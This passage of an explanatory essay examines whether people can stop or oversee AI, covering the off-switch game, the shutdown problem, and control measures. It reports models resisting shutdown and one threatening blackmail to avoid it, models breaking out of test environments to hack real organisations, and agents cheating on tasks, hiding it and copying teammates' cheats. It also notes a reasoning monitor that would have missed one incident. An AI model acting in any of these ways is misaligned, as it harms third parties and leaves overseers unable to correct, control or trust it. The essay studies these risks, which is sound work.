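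Developers might also be careful without a formal agreement if they expected to compete again. Suppose each will be careful as long as the other is, but will rush in every later round once the other has rushed. A developer that rushes first gets 70 instead of 50 in that round, but then 10 instead of 50 in every later one. It does better to stay careful if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But a developer that expects the winner to gain a permanent, decisive lead has no later rounds to consider, so it has the least reason to be careful when the stakes are highest.

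## What it takes for humans to be able to stop an AI

If rival AI systems and rival states fail to restrain a dangerous AI, people will have to do it themselves. Human control consists of noticing what an AI system does, stopping it, correcting it, and deciding what to use it for.

Suppose a bank uses an AI to approve loans. For its staff, noticing a fault would mean finding out that the system rejects everyone from one town. Stopping the system would mean halting its decisions that afternoon, and correcting it would mean retraining or replacing it so that the fault doesn't come back. Deciding what to use it for would mean that the bank, rather than its software supplier, chooses whether a machine should judge loans at all.

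A bank can have some of these abilities without the others. If it can stop the system but can't correct it, the bank must either keep making unfair loans or make none, so it may put off stopping the system. If the system's owner is a criminal, all four abilities protect other people only if someone else has them too.

### "We can always switch it off"

In 2016, Eric Schmidt, who later helped write the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, made a brief case for human control. According to Swoboda and colleagues, when asked about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though he worries mainly about misuse. His 2016 argument depends on four premises.

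1. Someone notices the danger in time.
2. That person has the authority to switch the system off, or can quickly reach someone who does.
3. The switch works on every copy.
4. The cost of stopping is bearable.
5. So people can switch off a dangerous AI before it causes a catastrophe.

If each of the four premises independently had a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be 81%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call shutdown switches and human supervisors "fallible bottlenecks" because each leaves a little risk.

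Bitcoin, the digital currency, shows how hard it can be to switch off even a program that has no goals and does nothing to protect itself. Thousands of computers run it, and anyone can add another. In 2021 China, which then had nearly half of the network's computing power, banned the work that keeps it running. The network lost about half its power within months, then recovered by around the end of the year as owners moved their machines abroad. Bitcoin was well known, but China had no authority over computers elsewhere, its ban didn't reach every copy, and the owners had too much money at stake to give up.

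To stop an AI in time, people have to notice the problem while stopping it can still prevent the harm. If an AI has helped someone make a pathogen, switching it off after the first patients fall ill won't stop the outbreak. How often people spot such problems early depends on how oversight works in practice.

Authority is easier to arrange, at least inside a company. An engineer on the night shift who sees an AI agent copying files it shouldn't touch may lack permission to halt a service with millions of customers, but the company can give her that permission in advance. Governments are still working out their powers. In September 2026 California's governor signed an executive order to explore new AI rules, including a possible "kill switch". But a state's authority ends at its borders, as China's did.

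Whether people can shut down every copy of an AI depends on where the copies are. A company that runs a closed model in its own data centres can end the program or cut the power without the model's cooperation. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded, or to a stolen one. An AI agent can also start other agents, so *Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any "subagents" it created have shut down too. The paper also allows for a system that can't shut down because its subagents won't.

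Stopping an AI will become more expensive as society comes to depend on it, but the cost matters even for a single company. If stopping a service costs $1 billion and the disaster it might cause would cost $100 billion, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 1%. But if a manager stopped the service every time the chance reached 1%, 99 out of 100 stops would prevent no disaster, and she would probably lose her job after the second or third.

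In *The Off Switch*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell classifies high costs and the difficulty of knowing when to stop as "ordinary" engineering challenges. He reserves "extraordinary" for an AI that acts to prevent its own shutdown. The ordinary challenges alone were enough to keep Bitcoin from being shut down.

### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

People may have chances to stop an AI other than switching off a finished system. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is not to build one. In 2023 Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would preserve people because it needed them to supply its energy and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen. It would need them until the economy was fully automated, and people could change course at many points before then. Swoboda and colleagues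 reconstruct the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" from such remarks.

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. These include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
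4. So people can prevent an existential catastrophe from superintelligence by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues expect checkpoints to be of little use once someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, and hack into weapons it wasn't authorized to use. It could also keep backups in many places and become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would disrupt society.

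They think humans have a better chance of stopping a dangerous AI before it is built. But people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they finished it, and then all agree not to finish it. Models have shown abilities that their developers didn't predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement has also been hard to reach. In 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause work on more powerful models for six months, and none of the leading developers did.

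The case against the later checkpoints depends on an AI being far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning all at once. This case is much weaker for an AI that could cause a catastrophe but lacks one of these skills. For example, if an AI can't break into a weapons system, refusing it access works. The checkpoints may therefore protect people best against AIs well short of superintelligence, although supporters of the checkpoints argument did not have such AIs in mind.

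Its conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because people can prevent the catastrophe only in the sense that a smoker can quit. That is reassuring only if people will make the right decisions, and the failed pause is evidence against that.

### The off-switch game

Every premise of the switch-off argument is harder to satisfy if the AI works against it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot aims only to do what is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, and she knows the action's value. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

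Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best to wait, because her decision gives it information it didn't have.

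If she makes the wrong choice one time in five, she allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The robot still waits, and would do so unless she was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects to gain 10 by acting but only 8 by waiting, because she would stop it by mistake one time in five. So it no longer defers to her, even though it is as devoted to her interests as before.

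| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless human | Wait for a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With the human who errs, the robot stops waiting once its confidence passes about 89%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the incentive to wait as

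Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the chance that she allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Δ is provably never negative if she always chooses correctly, and it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In the example, Δ is 6 with a human who never errs, 3.2 with one who sometimes does, and −2 for the robot that is certain.

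The robot's deference therefore depends on its own uncertainty and on the human's judgement. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

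A robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions, so developers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. In the model, this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so deference may reduce usefulness most in the most versatile systems.

The game also assumes that the robot can get information only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and an AI who each know things the other doesn't. It finds that giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how much the AI defers, so informing the human better doesn't necessarily make the AI more obedient.

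A more basic limit is that the game assumes the AI has the right goal. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the assumptions: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. A misaligned AI breaks the first assumption. If its goal is to raise a company's share price, an engineer reaching for the switch gives it no information about whether that goal is right. The game can guide the design of an AI that accepts shutdown, but it doesn't show that people could stop one that was built wrongly.

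### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build an AI that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong, which they called a corrigible AI. It would let its programmers alter it or switch it off, and it wouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It would tend to repair a broken shutdown button, and would preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changed. One approach is to make the AI indifferent to being switched off, but then it would have no reason to keep the button working and might break it by accident.

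*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) poses the narrower task of designing an AI that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement is needed because an object that does nothing would satisfy the others. The task becomes difficult when the AI knows about the button and can interfere with it. MuZero, a game-playing program, causes no trouble because it doesn't know that anyone could switch it off.

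Thornley proves three theorems about such systems. Roughly, an AI that prefers the shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause that. An AI with enough preferences to be useful will usually prefer one or the other. An AI patient enough to be useful will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal now to control the button later.

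The middle theorem is the least obvious. Imagine an AI that discovers between zero and five facts over a life that can be short or long. At either length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four to a short life with three, and a short life with four to a long life with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the AI can be indifferent in at most six of them, so it has a reason to care about the button in at least 30.

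The theorems rest on assumptions that developers could try to violate. One is that the AI does not object to tampering with the button in itself. Developers could train it to object, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the aversion was broad and strong enough, because people are poor at predicting what AI systems do. Another is that the AI can rank any two outcomes. An AI might instead have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts each contained. Thornley has since worked on training AI systems to lack such preferences.

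### Whether the problem supports fears of catastrophe

The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that it is hard to build a competent AI that will shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. It isn't enough to show that an AI would keep doing sums after someone tells it to stop, since that would only be a nuisance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown the stronger claim.

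Thorstad answers Thornley by comparing an AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, so an AI that cares about people should become less keen to continue, as the robot in the off-switch game does. It may also dislike disobeying. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the shutdown problem have to assume an AI so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. An AI can fail to do exactly what people want without being nearly that indifferent, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him without being a danger to him.

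Critics could answer that they fear indifference to people, which a system could have without malice if its training rewarded something else. They could also note that in Thorstad's example, the AI decides how to respond after the request is made. An AI that expected a request could act earlier, by hiding whatever would lead someone to make it. Thorstad's definition of the problem rules out preventing requests, but the dog example shows only what happens after a request is made.

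Thorstad also rejects a mathematical model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which an AI is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. On that assumption, knowing how an AI was trained is almost no help in predicting how it will behave in a new situation. He objects that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one. Today's AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, so his objection is fair. But they can apply the wrong lesson, like the agent that kept going to where the coin used to be.

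Experimental evidence that models resist shutdown is harder to dismiss. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad replies that this was one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

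A much larger test followed in October. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then asked seven models what they would do next. In the 63,000 main tests, the models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. They failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. In smaller tests without signatures, the team also planted false requests in files that the agents read. The results below are for the set of tasks with the most failures.

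| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request it could check | Ignored or refused a genuine request it couldn't check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
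| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These results support Thorstad's view that clear requests usually work. They also show why a stop switch needs a way to verify who is using it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, but a saboteur could stop it too. Fable 5 was almost impossible to fool, but when requests were unsigned, it kept working after nearly a quarter of the genuine ones.

Some agents didn't stop even after confirming that the request to stop was genuine. Others treated the request as a reason to hurry. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". That looks more like misplaced diligence than a wish to survive, but either way the agent keeps working when the operator needs it to stop.

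Biyani and colleagues tested only whether an agent complies once it receives a request. An agent that talked its operator out of making one would get a perfect score. An earlier experiment by Anthropic gives some reason to worry about this. Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. No real person was at risk, so Thorstad can say that this too falls short of a catastrophe. His critics can answer that nobody could safely run the experiment he wants, and that Schmidt's argument needs positive evidence that the switch will work.

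Thorstad's other concern is that precautions can make an agent perform worse, a loss he calls a "safety tax". Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained simple agents to have no preference between short and long lives. In Thorstad's example, such an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button that lengthens the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets both coins. The neutral agent chooses between the short and long games at random, so it collects fewer coins on average. Adding coins to the longer game can make this loss arbitrarily large.

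The example is a weak objection, because the neutral agent loses only the coins it could have won by postponing its own shutdown, and its designers wanted to discourage postponing shutdown. But neutrality does make an agent less useful when staying on longer is harmless and helpful, as when a delivery robot has to recharge its battery to finish its round. A company might accept that loss in an AI that runs a power grid but not in a delivery robot.

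## How reliable human oversight is

An off switch is useless unless someone overseeing the AI notices in time that it should stop. Some researchers think good oversight can keep AI safe even if developers never learn to give their systems the right goals.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people have many options between sealing a superintelligence inside a computer and approving everything an AI does. Auditors can test a system before its release and periodically afterwards. Monitors can watch it run and call in a person when it behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe leaves a system in a harmless state when something breaks, and a circuit breaker halts it when activity passes a set limit. Stock markets added circuit breakers after a sudden crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.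 Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its invoices. It can restrict the agent to approved suppliers and a maximum of £5,000 per payment, alert a manager if the agent makes more than 50 payments in an hour, and have an accountant check a sample every month. None of these controls requires knowing the agent's goals. If the agent's training went wrong, the company could still lose money, but probably not enough to ruin it.

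Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can identify who is using it for harm. The same email might be honest marketing or attempted fraud, and a model could distinguish them only if it had a lot of information about the sender. Providing those private details would break the principle of least privilege and give thieves something new to steal. They would rather rely on spam filters and browser warnings, which work no matter who wrote the email. They do credit alignment with making chatbots less harmful.

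The AI Futures Project agrees that control belongs in any safety plan. It thinks control measures suit AI near the human level, when even a mediocre system can give people time to find something better, but it expects them to fail against a far more capable adversary. People who work on ordinary computer security can assume that they know which programs to trust, such as a spam filter, that attackers will spend only so much effort on one target, and that the legal system will survive the attack. An intelligence agency faces stronger enemies, so it also works hard to find out whether its own staff are loyal. The group thinks people who build superintelligence will likewise need to ensure that the AI itself is on their side, which is the aim of alignment.

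The disagreement is mostly about how capable AI will become, and nothing in recent AI progress suggests that it will stay near the human level. Limiting an agent's permissions has one advantage over other safeguards, because an agent with no route to a bank account can't empty it, however clever it is. But a cleverer agent may find a route that its owner overlooked, and owners who want more useful agents will keep granting them more permissions.

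Audits can fail even at today's level of capability. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals had no goals and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but it had still looked accurate in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

### How well people supervise machines

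Human reviewers tend to accept bad advice from a machine. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan. Half the doctors could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. The doctors given the flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). The errors lowered scores even though all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI and were free to ignore the advice.

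Overseers may also lose the skills they need to catch mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found a possibly precancerous growth in 28% of patients before and 22% after. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, but a drop of that size within months is worrying.

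The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations, but the pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, working together improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54. If that pattern holds, human review will become less useful as AI improves, unless people change how they do it.

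Experience makes people less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions, but doesn't protect them enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The problem is older than modern AI. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitoring a simulated flight without an automatic aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Students with an aid responded correctly to 59% of the events that it failed to point out.

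None of these experiments tested whether people would stop a catastrophe. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she reliably vetoes the worst decisions, and people may pay more attention when millions of lives are at stake. A supervisor could also form her own opinion before she sees the AI's, which should make her harder to mislead, but then she has to do the work that companies usually buy AI to avoid.

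### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, in records that its first search had missed. Meta and Google admitted similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

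All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. The three models that Anthropic has studied in depth reached different conclusions about what they found.

| Model | What it concluded about the real systems | What it did |
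|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real, but belonged to the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't | Continued |
| Internal research model | They were simulated, and later that they were real | Stopped when it changed its mind |

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real targets after trying and failing to end its task.

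Nobody noticed these incidents for months. Anthropic found the first three on 24 July, and the earliest of them dated from April. The fourth dated from January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. When Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, the repository's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

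The delay was partly due to how rare the break-ins were and how many records there were to search. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review involved break-ins at real organisations, so someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. For its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, and a first check flagged 9.2 million of them. Even at one minute each, a person working full time would need about 77 years to read the flagged records, and some of the runs in the incidents had lasted more than a day. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, and it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring as long as Claude doesn't overlook the kinds of misbehaviour it is prone to itself.

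People then misjudged the evidence once they had it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

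Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but usually behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that hadn't been working on the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals of their own.

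Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a milder case from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to send it more than a handful of messages. Auditors can test only the situations they think of, and a more versatile system will meet more that they didn't anticipate.

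The company has since checked whether newer safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this behaviour reliably. The filters that come with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents, and those in a coding product would have stopped two. But a new type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most worrying of the three. These results support using several kinds of monitor together, though safeguards can be expected to do well on incidents their designers already know about.

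Supporters of ordinary control can reasonably argue that the incidents support their view. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks that isolating the tests from the internet, as everyone intended, would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation is basic security practice and doesn't require solving alignment first. But Anthropic and its testing partner specialise in this work and still didn't notice the mistake for months, which is a reason to doubt that a typical hospital or bank would do better.

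Anthropic was also investigating itself, though it has signed an agreement that gives METR access to its staff and records for an independent investigation. Its finding that the models hid nothing covers only these four incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident, from an AISI test, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions online. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on the British findings about both companies' agents.

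### Agents that cheat

Misbehaviour is much more common in everyday tasks, though usually far less serious. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

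| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. But the gap between the best and worst models is very large, and Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, so developers can evidently reduce cheating when they try.

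A 0.8% cheating rate is low for one task but not for a company that runs thousands. If real tasks offered as many temptations as Gray Swan's, and each run were independent, an agent with that rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks. Almost none of this cheating would be dangerous, but it matters for oversight because a cheating agent may report that it did the work properly, and a busy supervisor may read only the report.

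Supervisors can't rely on asking an AI agent whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can also miss cheating, and proposes planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can recognise when an agent takes one. This gives researchers a reliable measurement, but supervisors of real work still have to catch shortcuts that nobody planted.

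Cheating can also spread among AI agents that see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. When agents that had once seen a cheat accepted were given a new problem, with no earlier work to copy, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

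Agents in these experiments were told that work would count if it passed the visible tests, which made cheating tempting, so cheating may be less common elsewhere. But the results show a weakness in a common kind of oversight, in which a reviewer checks work and rejects what is bad. If the rejected work stays where other agents can see it, it may cause several more failures. Supervisors of large groups of agents would also have to remove it before other agents read it.

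### How small risks add up

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give three reasons for doubting that human oversight would save humanity over thousands of years, even if it became so good that it very rarely failed catastrophically.

Monitoring code, like shutdown switches, is a bottleneck in human oversight that can fail. More money and care can make each step more reliable, but not perfect.

Small risks of disaster also add up across the many AI systems that will run in many places under different kinds of oversight. The philosophers expect the danger to grow as the systems become more capable, because methods that worked on older systems may not work on newer ones.

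Their third objection is that a new capability will sometimes arrive before anyone knows how to control it, even if AI on average improves safety as fast as it increases danger. They also make this objection to a balance between rival AI systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that safety tempts developers to take more risk, because the makers of a perfectly controlled system can often get a lot more power from it by giving up a little control.

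The arithmetic is simple. If p₁ is the risk of catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on, the chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For small risks, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is close to e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), so the long-run chance depends on the sum of the yearly risks. If the yearly risk is constant, the sum grows without limit. If the risk is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, the sum never exceeds 20%, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82%.

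| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every decade but never below 0.1% | 82% | 32% |
| 1%, halving every decade, plus a 3% danger at the end of each century | 82% | 60% |

The third row represents the first objection, that some step can always fail, and the fourth row represents the third objection, that safety sometimes falls behind. Both objections make a large difference over a thousand years but almost none over fifty. The starting level matters more to someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years, since more than half of the risk in the second row falls in the first decade.

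The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each year's risk as independent. If nobody knows whether a safeguard works, the risks in different years are correlated. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. The average is 0.1%, as in the first row, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 57% instead of 37%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that risks accumulate only if they are not perfectly correlated, so this corrects the size of their estimate but does not refute their argument.

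Recent evidence is mixed on whether the risk is falling. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so its result describes the model's behaviour rather than the risk to the public.

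The risk of accidents depends on the number of agents as well as how each one behaves. The world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of agents grew that much and each became half as likely to cause an accident, the expected number of accidents would still rise 2.3-fold. To halve the total risk every decade, developers would have to cut each agent's risk by much more than half each year, at least until the growth slowed.

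Commercial aviation has become much safer over time. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight had fallen by about half every decade since the late 1960s, from one in 350,000 boardings to one in 13.7 million. Much of that improvement came from careful investigation of accidents. The incidents of summer 2026 gave AI developers something similar to study, and did little harm. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an accident, and then added the tests it had been missing. But airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of later flights. Lessons about an AI model may not carry over as well, because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic was already testing Mythos 5.1 when it published its explanation of what Mythos 5 had done.

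## How people could give up control without a takeover

Oversight helps only while people can act on what they find. They could lose that ability by handing over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back, even if no AI ever disobeyed an order. Parliaments would still pass laws, shareholders would elect boards, and every AI system would have an off switch, but using these powers against AI would do more harm than people could bear.

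*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could give up control even if AI improved in small steps and no AI system tried to seize power.

### Tasks, decisions and the power to take them back

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI to forecast how much milk shops will need. If an employee places the order, the wholesaler has delegated a task. If the AI places the order, the wholesaler has delegated a decision. Once the wholesaler has no one who can order milk without the AI, and couldn't find anyone soon, it has also given up the power to take the decision back. Managers choose to delegate tasks and decisions, often for good reasons, but the power to take them back can disappear without anyone choosing to give it up, as experienced employees leave.

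Delegation alone therefore doesn't disempower people. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The wholesaler's contract might let it cancel the AI service at any time, but that right is worth little if nothing can replace the service.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also can't function without people, which is easy to overlook because it has been true of every economy and state so far.

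Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies supply coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, most people would no longer earn wages, and companies would gain less from making what people want.

Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think these needs gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If workers' share of income is a rough guide to what their work contributes, a strike by half of them would cut a country's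 output by about 30% today. If that share fell to 6%, the same strike would cut output by 3%, and the government might wait for it to end.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined all its followers would tend to die out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read could sustain such an ideology without human followers. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since nearly everything AI writes today still needs a human audience.

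People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that taxes companies. But companies that profit from replacing workers with AI can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, win weaker rules, and then replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of influence to make the next one harder to resist.

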